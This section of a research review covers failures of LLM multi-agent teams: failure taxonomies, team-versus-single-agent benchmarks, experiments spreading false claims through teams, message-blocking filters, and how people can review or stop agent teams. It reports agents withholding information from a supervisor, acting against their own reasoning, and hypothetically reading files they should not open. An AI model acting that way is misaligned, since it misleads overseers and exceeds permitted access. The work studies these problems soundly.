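### What Li and Tao think simulations leave out

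Li and Tao identify two mismatches between what developers of these simulations usually aim for and what a scientific simulation needs. The first is that an agent can play a role convincingly while making decisions in a completely different way from the person it represents. Developers tend to optimise for staying in character and avoiding contradictions, but a real voter or patient also has stable preferences, limited attention and something to lose.

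The second mismatch is that a society is more than people talking to each other. The same people may behave quite differently under a different voting rule, pricing system or recommendation algorithm. If a simulation contains only conversation, the researcher can represent a new algorithm only by describing it in a prompt, which tests how the model reacts to the description.

Their remedy is to write the simulation down as a Markov game, a mathematical description of several players whose actions change a shared situation step by step. Each step runs as follows:

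1. An exposure rule, which they call Vis, determines what each agent sees.
2. A scheduling rule, Sch, determines who acts.
3. The chosen agents act, based on what they have seen and on their current beliefs and memories.
4. Each agent's beliefs and memories update.
5. A transition rule changes the environment and the network of relationships.

The researcher also has to specify how the environment rewards or punishes actions, and what each agent knows at the start. Researchers are often careless about this initial knowledge. If every prompt contains the news of a new regulation, the researcher has assumed that everyone has heard of it. Park and colleagues avoided this in Smallville by telling only one agent about the party.

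The order in which agents act can change a simulation's result. Many programs let agents act one after another in a fixed order, so the last agent always responds to what the first has done, whereas real people often act at the same time and miss much of what others do. If the program specifies the schedule (Sch) explicitly, a researcher can change the order and check whether the conclusion still holds.

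Li and Tao offer no experiment, and they say their formulation doesn't guarantee a valid simulation. Every rule could be specified and still be wrong. The formulation is useful because it would let a critic see which rule to dispute, and change one rule while holding the rest constant.

### Agents that are too lifelike

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object from a different direction. They think a model explains something by leaving most of reality out, and that lifelike agents put too much of it back in. Their argument is a thought experiment with the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how new products spread:

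share of people who adopt now = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other adopters. With Zeng and colleagues' baseline values, p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, about 1% of people adopt in the first step. Once half of them have the product, another 4.25% adopt in the next step. Doubling q raises that figure to 8%, and the increase clearly comes from the change in q.

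Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 conversing agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. They run into five dilemmas:

- **Time:** A step in the Bass model often stands for a year, but a conversation takes minutes. Either one chat represents a year of changing opinions, or the researcher has to simulate a year of chats.
- **Intervention:** Agents left alone may talk about the weather or never finish. If the researcher restricts the topic and the number of turns, the conversation is no longer spontaneous.
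- **Rules:** If the prompt tells agents to count how many friends have adopted, the conversation is superfluous and the old formula is back.
- **Character:** Stony should stay cautious but also adapt over the decades. Too much consistency freezes him, and too little lets a single made-up anecdote win him over.
- **Interpretation:** The result is an adoption curve and a mountain of dialogue, with no p or q to adjust if the curve looks wrong.

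They call the outcome an "uncanny valley", in which the agents are too detailed to clarify a mechanism and too constrained to be realistic.

The last dilemma seems to me the most serious, but the experiment doesn't show that it is unavoidable. Zeng and colleagues never built the system, and they took the more feasible option when they faced a choice, so they describe one plausible way such a project could run into trouble. If a simulation had an explicit exposure rule, as Li and Tao propose, researchers could adjust that rule even if the agents' own decisions stayed opaque. Zeng and colleagues still recommend language-model agents where the conversation itself is the subject, such as in mock trials, classroom exercises and negotiation training.

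### Restricting simulation to bounded uses

Wu and colleagues would keep the method but limit the claims researchers make with it, based on whether simulated people match real ones on average and differ from each other as much as real people do.

One example is a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but fell between those peaks much less often. Wu and colleagues would accept such a simulation as evidence of a qualitative group pattern, but they would be wary of exact proportions drawn from it and warier still of any individual agent's path. If the average is also wrong, as in the example of 56% support, they consider the simulation significantly compromised as a way to learn about real people.

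How much variety a simulation needs depends on the question. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation produces divided neighbourhoods even when everyone has the same preferences, but tipping points and polarisation usually depend on people who differ from the majority. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found nine whose questions required a lot of variety, but only four of those checked both the average and the spread. However, 18 of the 21 made only the kind of qualitative group claim that the proposal allows. Wu and colleagues chose prominent papers, so the rest of the field may be less careful.

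### The proponents' replies

Wu and colleagues draw their summary of the case for simulation mostly from a 2025 position paper by Anthis and colleagues, who argue that simulations could overcome the cost and logistics of research with human subjects, and that problems of bias and diversity are manageable. On this view, researchers can measure and reduce the 6-point lean. This is a reasonable reply to the arithmetic, which shows only that adding agents won't remove the lean. But measuring it requires data from real people, so the savings are largest where researchers can reuse human data they already have.

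A second reply is that sufficiently human agents would produce realistic group behaviour by themselves, so the environment is secondary. Its supporters point to results such as those of Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and reproduced many of the relationships between background, attitudes and votes. Li and Tao answer that even with a perfect copy of a person, we wouldn't know which posts a platform would show them. Their answer is weaker for a one-off survey, where the environment is little more than a questionnaire.

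Critics of Li and Tao's formulation also worry that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of older models and reduce the agents to narrating a fixed mechanism. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and program settings, where they are harder to find. I think they are right, and the older models are not an especially high standard anyway. Zhao and colleagues cite Eckhart Arnold's judgement that thirty years of simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all with clear rules, produced practically no successful empirical applications.

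Simulations can also be useful without being right about mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues describe a university emergency team that spent a year designing simulations with researchers. The team distrusted the predictions, but the simulations' mistakes reminded members of things they knew and hadn't written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps in an evacuation.

The strongest reply is that forecasting doesn't require an explanation. Zhao and colleagues accept this for situations where forecasts can be compared with observed outcomes. But Wu and colleagues point out that a model asked to "predict" a past event may have read about it in training, and that removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't reliably solve this problem. A fair test would need forecasts recorded before the event, and even good results would be weak evidence about a policy that nobody has tried.

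## Benchmarks and run records: is a team's output correct?

There are theoretical reasons to expect a team to make more mistakes than a single agent, and others to expect fewer, so the question can only be settled by measurement. Researchers have measured this in two main ways. Some read the records of runs and classify what went wrong. Others give the same tasks to a single agent and to differently organised teams, and compare the success rates. Both kinds of study show that teams often fail at tasks with a checkable answer. The comparisons also show that a team can do far better or far worse than a single agent, depending mostly on the task.

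### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected records from seven open-source frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Each record is the full log of what the agents wrote and did in one run, averaging more than 15,000 lines. Six of the frameworks, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. Most of the frameworks had different tasks, so these rates don't rank them, but ChatDev and MetaGPT both wrote programs for the same list of requests, such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku. MetaGPT got 40% right and ChatDev 33%. Each system's developers had found their own clearly better, but Cemri, Pan and colleagues, who built neither, found that both did poorly and differed little.

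Cemri and colleagues derived the failure types using grounded theory, a social science method that draws categories from the material rather than from a prior hypothesis. Annotators read more than 150 records from five of the frameworks, describing each problem and comparing and grouping their descriptions, until further records added nothing new. This took each annotator over 20 hours.

Three annotators then labelled the same five records separately, to test whether the definitions were clear. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was only 0.24. After they rewrote the definitions, kappa was 0.92 on five new records and then 0.84 on five more. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those two rounds. That is a good score, but it comes from ten records and from people who had written the definitions together.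 On two frameworks that were not used to develop the types, kappa was 0.79.

The result was 14 types of failure in three groups. The percentages below are shares of all the failures found in just over 200 records, and one run can contain several failures.

| Group | Share | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 42% | Repeating steps (17%), not meeting the task's requirements (11%), not recognising that the task is finished (10%), losing the conversation history (3%), stepping out of role (0.5%) |
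| Inter-agent misalignment | 37% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14%), guessing instead of asking (12%), drifting off the task (7%), restarting the conversation (2%), withholding information (2%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
| Task verification | 21% | Stopping too early (8%), missing or incomplete checks (7%), wrong checks (7%) |

The largest type of failure under "inter-agent misalignment" is an action that doesn't match the agent's own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. A single agent can also repeat steps, the most common type of failure overall. The two types that most clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 2% of the failures. So we can't tell from these shares how many of the failures came from working as a team.

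The shares are also less precise than they look. A diagram of the method in the same April 2025 version gives the groups' shares as 37%, 31% and 31%, probably from an earlier count. People labelled only part of the material, and OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest. In a test against the human labels, o1 found 77% of the failures the annotators marked, and 83% of the failures it flagged were correct. But the test used only the five records from the last round of the agreement study.

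The dataset has grown since then. The NeurIPS conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has more than 1,600 labelled records from the seven frameworks, though the types are still derived from 150 records. If a model also did most of the new labelling, the extra records make the shares more precise but do little to confirm that the labels are right.

### A login that never worked

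One of the failed runs comes from AppWorld, where a supervisor agent directs specialists that each operate an application, such as Gmail or Spotify. The task required logging in to a phone app.

1. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password.
2. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which stated that the username was the account's phone number.
3. It tried to log in with the email address anyway.
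4. The app rejected the credentials.
5. The phone agent told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the right ones, without mentioning the phone number.

More failed logins followed, and the team never completed the task. Cemri and colleagues classify this as withholding information, though they note that the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification. The phone agent's mistake is a third possible cause, since it had access to the requirement when it entered the email address. A single agent could have made the same mistake, but it might have recovered more easily because the documentation would still have been in its prompt when it looked for why the login failed.

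A list of a run's failures doesn't show which one decided the outcome. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. It reports that on an existing benchmark, the best automated methods found the right step about 15% of the time in records of 10 steps and almost never in records approaching 100 steps. The paper's method improves accuracy by up to 8%, which still leaves most decisive errors unfound.

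Changing the system and running it again is a more direct way to find causes. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, keeping GPT-4o as the model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an extra check against the program's overall purpose raised it by 15.6 percentage points. The existing reviewers had mostly checked whether the code compiled and had comments, so one chess program passed every review but still accepted illegal moves.

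Cemri and colleagues conclude from these experiments that many failures come from the system's design and that better models alone won't remove them. The experiments support the first claim but don't test the second, because the model stayed the same throughout.

### The same tasks with different teams

Records of team runs can't establish whether a single agent would have failed as well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave six sets of tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of team:

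- **Independent:** The agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** An orchestrator divides the work, collects the results and can send agents back for another round.
- **Decentralised:** Every agent exchanges messages with every other, in rounds of debate that aim at a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** An orchestrator directs the work, and the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

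The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. Prompts and tools were identical. A team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. The percentages for the teams are changes relative to the single agent, so +81% in the first row means a rise from 35% to 63%.

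| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
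| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average across all the tasks and team structures, but the effect depended mainly on whether the work could be divided into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The messages between them used up steps that the task needed.

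For software fixes and command-line work, Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per combination because of the cost, so gaps of a few per cent there mean little. The independent team is also a weak version of parallel work, because many real systems compare several answers or take a vote, and the experiment doesn't cover those. Although the number of steps was matched, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, so a team that only equals the single agent's score costs more to run.

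Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The three sets of tasks above that threshold roughly fit, since teams made small gains at best. The rule is less useful below the threshold, where teams gained a great deal on financial analysis, little on web research and almost nothing on command-line work, although a single agent's success rate was similar on all three. The threshold is also uncertain, because Kim and colleagues derive it partly from an estimated effect of adding agents that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

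Their statistical model of all 260 results picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, against 20% for a random choice. It predicts success rates much less well. The model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents together account for 36% of the variation in held-out results. Adding the single agent's success rate and all the measures of how the agents coordinate raises this to only 37%, while increasing the number of parameters from 4 to 20. On AIC, a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the full model is the worst of the four they compared. How the agents coordinate may well matter, but these measurements don't capture much of it.

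### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. The single agent failed 53% of the time on average, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The revised version of the study, which includes runs made after February 2026, distinguishes two measures. The first compares failure rates:

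task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%. The factor is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, so here it is 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.2. Kim and colleagues put the range at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The factor varies a good deal by task: it is 0.57 for the centralised team on financial analysis and 1.9 for the independent team on Minecraft planning.

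The second measure, "trace-level" amplification, uses the tokens in the run records to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level, as are 5.1 for hybrid teams and 7.8 for decentralised ones. On both measures, independent teams do worse than teams with some form of checking, which fits the theoretical point that unchecked errors spread. But trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues had controlled for the other measures of coordination. They attribute the differences between structures mainly to efficiency and overhead. The task-level figure is the one that measures how much more often a team gets the answer wrong.

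### Debates that settle on the wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked more closely at conversation in teams that debate a question over several rounds before answering. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance, ethics and coding, and classified the 3,211 runs that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Language models did most of the sorting, using six broad categories and finer types within them. As a check, three annotators described the problems in 200 failed runs before seeing the categories, and 93% of those problems matched one of the finer types.

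Of the failed debates, 94.9% contained a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% contained a faulty consensus. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct a mistake.

Counting errors in failed debates alone can't show which errors cause failure, so the comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of the debates in each group, and errors in using tools or evidence occurred in 39% of successful debates and 38% of failed ones. The groups differed much more in premature consensus, which occurred in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. They also differed in how often a wrong framing of the question persisted to the end, which happened in 8% of successful debates and 60% of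 failed ones.

Many of the failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Individual reasoning errors then became less common and consensus errors more common.

Pitre and colleagues also compared designs that differed in only one respect, using the same questions:

- Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, by far the largest effect.
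- Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but more correct minority answers were lost.
- A hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth between answers, but they failed about as often.
- Explicit roles made no detectable difference.

The result on roles differs from ChatDev's, where role descriptions helped a great deal. Perhaps roles matter more when agents do different jobs, such as programming and testing, than when they all answer the same question.

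The same patterns appear in forecasting. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that estimated the odds of events traded on prediction markets. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave confident probabilities without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both cases fit Cemri and colleagues' failure types, but a third, in which the agents settled near the midpoint, did not fit any one type cleanly.

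Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure types also fit less well when the agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each hold private information and don't share a workspace. Three of the types, including the most common one (repeating steps), assume a shared process, so they don't apply to these agents. The agents also fail in ways the 14 types don't cover, such as never discovering that another agent has the capability the task needs.

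### Have better models removed the failures?

Better models have reduced some of the failures, but there is no good evidence that they have removed them, partly because none of these studies reports on teams of the strongest models of late 2026. The best models Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the largest being GPT-OSS-120B.

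Some failures depend on the model. *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, and found that many runs produced no answer because an agent had not written its output in the required format. These format errors made up 53% of failures on a set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. *MASLab* picked this case as an outlier, and a stronger model would probably make fewer format errors.

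Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every structure, with no sign that the improvement sped up or levelled off. A team's advantage tended to shrink as the single agent improved. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate of Google's models by 164%, from 28% for a single agent, but raised that of OpenAI's models by only 70%, from 46.5%. Better models can therefore reduce failures while weakening the case for using a team.

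Failures of group judgement seem more persistent. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, the choice of model made no statistically significant difference to premature consensus, wrong framing or ignored corrections, though the range of models was limited. Researchers still use Cemri and colleagues' failure types to diagnose newer systems. For example, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies them to teams that adapt their own structure and run on GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

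*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of agents in general. It finds substantial, credible progress in choosing the right tool for a single request, in short web tasks and in narrowly defined coding. It also describes a benchmark for planning travel itineraries under many simultaneous constraints. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, stronger reasoning models about 10%, and reasoning models combined with external formal checks about 65%. The external checks added far more than the better models did, which agrees with the advice to use checks that don't share the model's mistakes. However, this result is about planning rather than teams, and only two of the 27 papers focus on coordination between agents, so the review has little evidence about teams.

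### Work that has no answer key

Both designs require somebody to decide whether a run succeeded. This is feasible for a mathematics problem or software with good tests. Kim and colleagues left out measures that need subjective human judgement, such as a solution's creativity, so their results don't cover teams that write strategies or design products. Answer keys aren't always reliable either. Albayaydh and colleagues describe evidence that models have seen some test questions in training, that some tasks leak their own solutions and that some test suites are too lenient. ChatDev's chess program could easily have passed a lenient suite.

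A team can produce a correct result inefficiently. In one AppWorld run, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch the first ten songs of a playlist one at a time, although a single request would have been enough. Cemri and colleagues left inefficiency, security and robustness out of their taxonomy to concentrate on correctness.

This omission is most serious when a run affects people outside the task. A benchmark scores a run by whether it met the request, so a team that met it by reading files it should not have opened would still count as a success. The records count the failed login as one failed task, but on a live service the repeated attempts might also have locked the account's owner out.

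When agents act for different people, whether an output is correct depends on whose interests count. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, some of Cemri and colleagues' failure types change their meaning when the scorer judges each agent by what its principal, the person it acts for, wanted. If two agents negotiate a price, for instance, withholding information may be both a failure of the team and what one of the principals asked for.

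## Experiments with faulty members: can a team be kept under control?

It is rarely possible to tell from the record of a run which mistake started a failure, but researchers can introduce a mistake themselves. They run a team normally, then run it again on the same tasks with one false statement in circulation or one faulty member, and measure the difference. Because they know what the fault was and where it entered, they can trace it from agent to agent.

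These experiments suggest that small teams often pass on a false statement without challenging it, and that a check able to block messages contains most of the damage. Teams cope more easily with an agent that produces nothing than with one that produces errors. The experiments provide less evidence about the people who have to decide what a team may do and when to stop it.

### How one false statement spreads

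In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built teams of three or four agents in six common frameworks and gave one agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. After each message, they measured the share of agents that had adopted the error. They counted an agent if its output stated the error or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

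How the error spread depended on who reads whose messages:

- In chain-shaped teams (LangChain and MetaGPT), each agent hands its work to the next, and the share rose one step at a time.
- In teams with a coordinator (LangGraph and CrewAI), the share jumped as soon as the coordinator had adopted the error, because every worker takes instructions from it.
- In densely connected teams (AutoGen and CAMEL), everyone reads the whole conversation, and the error reached all the agents within about three messages.

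The densely connected teams had three agents and the others had four, so part of the difference in speed comes from team size. In five of the six frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in LangChain an average of 89% did. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If β is the chance that one message from an agent with the error convinces its reader, then:

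chance of adopting the error = 1 − (1 − β)^k

Here k is the number of agents with the error whose messages the reader sees. With β = 0.3, one such agent convinces the reader 30% of the time and three convince it 66% of the time, so the error spreads faster when agents are densely connected. The full model also includes a rate δ at which agents drop the error. It predicts that the error will spread at first when β × ρ > δ, where ρ is calculated from the pattern of connections. For five agents who all read each other, ρ is 4, and for a coordinator with four workers it is 2.

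For a one-way chain, ρ is 0, so the rule predicts no growth, yet the error reached every agent in the MetaGPT chain. An error can do damage in one pass down a chain, without circulating. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

In teams with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of them in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder, but their measurement only partly supports this. It counts the rounds of contaminated work before somebody intervenes, which will almost always be higher for a later intervention. This shows how much work a late correction has to undo, but not how often the correction fails.

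### A filter that can block messages

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. The filter passes claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message. If the sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the filter removes it and sends the rest of the message.

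The filter has three settings for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast setting passes them on with a warning label. The balanced setting checks only those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers, and the strict setting checks them all against a knowledge base.

Xie and colleagues tested three frameworks and inserted an error in every run. Some errors were plain false claims and others were designed to deceive. For comparison, they also tried having agents review their own messages, a guard that judges whole messages, and a guard that controls which agent may hand over to which.

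| Method | Final output free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Guard on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
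| Guard on handovers | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The two guards kept the error out of most final outputs, but mainly by sacrificing the work, since few of their runs produced anything usable. Self-review appears to use few tokens because the token column leaves out failed runs. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, a usable result takes roughly 40,000 tokens with self-review and 24,000 with the fast filter. The strict setting is harder to justify because it uses 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast one for five more usable runs in every hundred.

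The filter was less reliable on LangGraph, where its fast setting kept the error out of only 58% of runs in the worst condition. The tasks also favoured the filter because they came from data analysis, mathematics and school science, where a knowledge base can hold the right answer. The filter would have much less to check against if a team were writing a business strategy.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the filter one at a time. When the filter could detect errors but not block messages or send them back, it barely helped. It kept the error out of 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no filter, and used more tokens than any other reduced version.

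### Which team designs lose the least

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much a faulty agent worsened its team's results, not how far its errors spread. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while doing its usual job, or kept its instructions and altered some of the lines in its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts is better.

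The systems fall into three structures. In a linear team, work passes one way from agent to agent. In a flat team, agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent receives the work of agents that also talk among themselves. The size of the loss differs between versions of the study, but the ranking doesn't:

| Version | Hierarchical | Flat | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
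| 2025 preprint | 9.2% | 26.0% | 31.2% |
| Conference version (ICML 2025) | 5.5% | 10.5% | 23.7% |

The preprint's conclusion gives the hierarchical teams' loss as 12.1% with one method of inserting errors and 9.2% with the other, so the headline figure is the lower one.

With only two systems per structure, it's hard to say that hierarchy itself made the difference. One of the hierarchical systems is a debate in which two agents answer the same question and a judge sees both answers. If one debater is faulty, the judge can still choose the other's answer. Huang and colleagues give much the same explanation, which suggests that the benefit comes from duplicated work. A hierarchy that gave each worker a different part of the job would not have that protection.

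This result seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that errors took over whole teams with a coordinator. But Huang and colleagues mainly tested faulty workers, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments, errors that began with a worker also stayed fairly contained. When Huang and colleagues made the coordinator faulty instead, programming scores were lower than with a faulty worker (25.3 against 29.3 in CAMEL, and 22.0 against 26.8 in MetaGPT). So a coordinator can protect a team from its workers' mistakes, but the team has little protection when the coordinator itself is faulty.

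Programming had the largest loss, 24.7% in the preprint. Errors that let a program run but give the wrong answer did more harm than errors that stopped it from running. Errors that stopped a program from running barely affected Self-collaboration, a linear system, because it uses an ordinary compiler.

Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. Self-collaboration scored 76.2 on programming without a fault, 43.3 with a faulty agent, and 75.0 with a faulty agent and both remedies. The study's headline claim that checking recovers up to 96.4% of the loss comes from these scores. With altered messages, the recovery was about 93%. Checking did little harm when there was no fault, with a score of 76.8 using both remedies and 74.6 using only the instruction to challenge.

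### An agent that nobody waits for

Another approach is to build a team that doesn't depend on any particular member. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system whose agents have no roles and never address each other. Each agent works on the whole task, publishes partial results to a shared store, and searches the store for results it can use. Every published message lists the earlier messages it builds on.

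Qi and colleagues added an agent that failed at every step to groups searching software documentation for planted contradictions. The groups did about as well as they did without it. Groups with seven healthy agents found 19.4% of the contradictions in both cases. The failing agent published nothing, but the others could continue because no other agent was waiting for its output. In a competing system where all agents read one shared record, a single failing member brought the score below 1%, although that system had never exceeded 7% on this task.

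In another experiment, agents dropped out at random. When each agent missed four steps out of five on average, a group of eight solved 22% of a set of theorem-proving problems, compared with 49% when none were absent. A single agent with the same absences solved 2%. A system that routes everything through one coordinator lost more than half its score when agents missed one step in five.

These results are about missing work, and a false result would be harder to ignore. ScaleMAS ranks search results partly by how often later messages cite them. Citations seem to be a decent guide to quality, since messages that named the right evidence in a web research task received about twice as many as messages that named other documents. But a plausible false claim would also rank higher if several agents built on it. Messages stay in the store permanently, and agents can't see who wrote them, so they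 can't learn to discount an unreliable agent, though they can check what a message is based on before using it.

### Inserted faults and natural ones

Experiments with inserted faults give good evidence of how a team responds to errors, but not of how often errors occur in practice, because the researchers set the error rate. A design that keeps 95% of inserted errors under control could still do worse in practice than one that controls 80% but makes far fewer errors.

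The way a fault enters also matters. In Xie and colleagues' first experiment, the false notice was part of an agent's standing instructions, which agents are trained to follow. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final output in about 12% of runs or fewer in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematics, where the figure was 47%. The first experiment measured adoption by agents and the second measured errors in the final output, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many ordinary mistakes disappear before the final output. The near-total spread in the first experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a wrong instruction than about the effect of a chance mistake by one agent.

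Natural faults may also be harder to catch than inserted ones, because agents that run on the same model may share the weakness that caused the error. Inserting a fault into one agent leaves the other agents' judgement intact.

Huang and colleagues describe a case that fits this explanation. An agent had written a Fibonacci function with a wrong first value, and the researchers' software inserted a second error just below it. The other agent asked for a correction of the inserted error but didn't mention the original one. The first agent then fixed both while rewriting the code. This is a single example, but if it is typical, the recovery rates of 90% and more are too optimistic for errors the agents make themselves.

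The same case shows how an inserted error can improve a team's work by prompting a second look. Huang and colleagues saw gains of up to 12.1%, mostly in systems where agents debate or review each other. The loss after an inserted fault therefore reflects both the damage it does and any extra checking it prompts.

### People as the check

Whether people can keep a team under control depends on four practical questions:

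1. **Who assigns authority?** Somebody has to decide what each agent may read, change or spend, and which agents may direct others.
2. **Who reviews the work?** The reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to find a mistake, and the power to hold the work back.
3. **Who can stop the run?** This takes permission, a working switch and a warning that comes early enough.
4. **Who answers for the result?** If no one in particular has to explain a failure and repair it, nobody has much reason to do the other three jobs well.

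The experiments with agents are somewhat relevant to the first three. Since a coordinator's errors spread furthest, a person with limited time should probably look first at the instructions the coordinator receives and gives. The version of the filter that could detect errors but not block them resembles a human reviewer who can only comment. A team like ScaleMAS, which is barely affected by losing a member, will also be barely affected when a person switches one agent off. To stop the work, the operator has to be able to shut down every agent at once or cut off the shared store.

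The best evidence here on review comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers were using AI coding tools, not supervising teams like ChatDev's, but they also had to check work that arrived faster than people could read it.

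Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
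| With a written comment from a reviewing person | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, since there were three times as many and they reviewed 68% of them. But the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people's capacity for careful review is fairly fixed and that the extra load went into quick approvals. However, reviewers can also read a pull request carefully and approve it without commenting, and the data can't distinguish these approvals from quick ones.

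He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, such as more defects getting through. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse because they miss outages, code that becomes hard to maintain and defects that nobody has noticed yet. The unnoticed defects matter most, since a firm that reads less of its code will also notice fewer defects.

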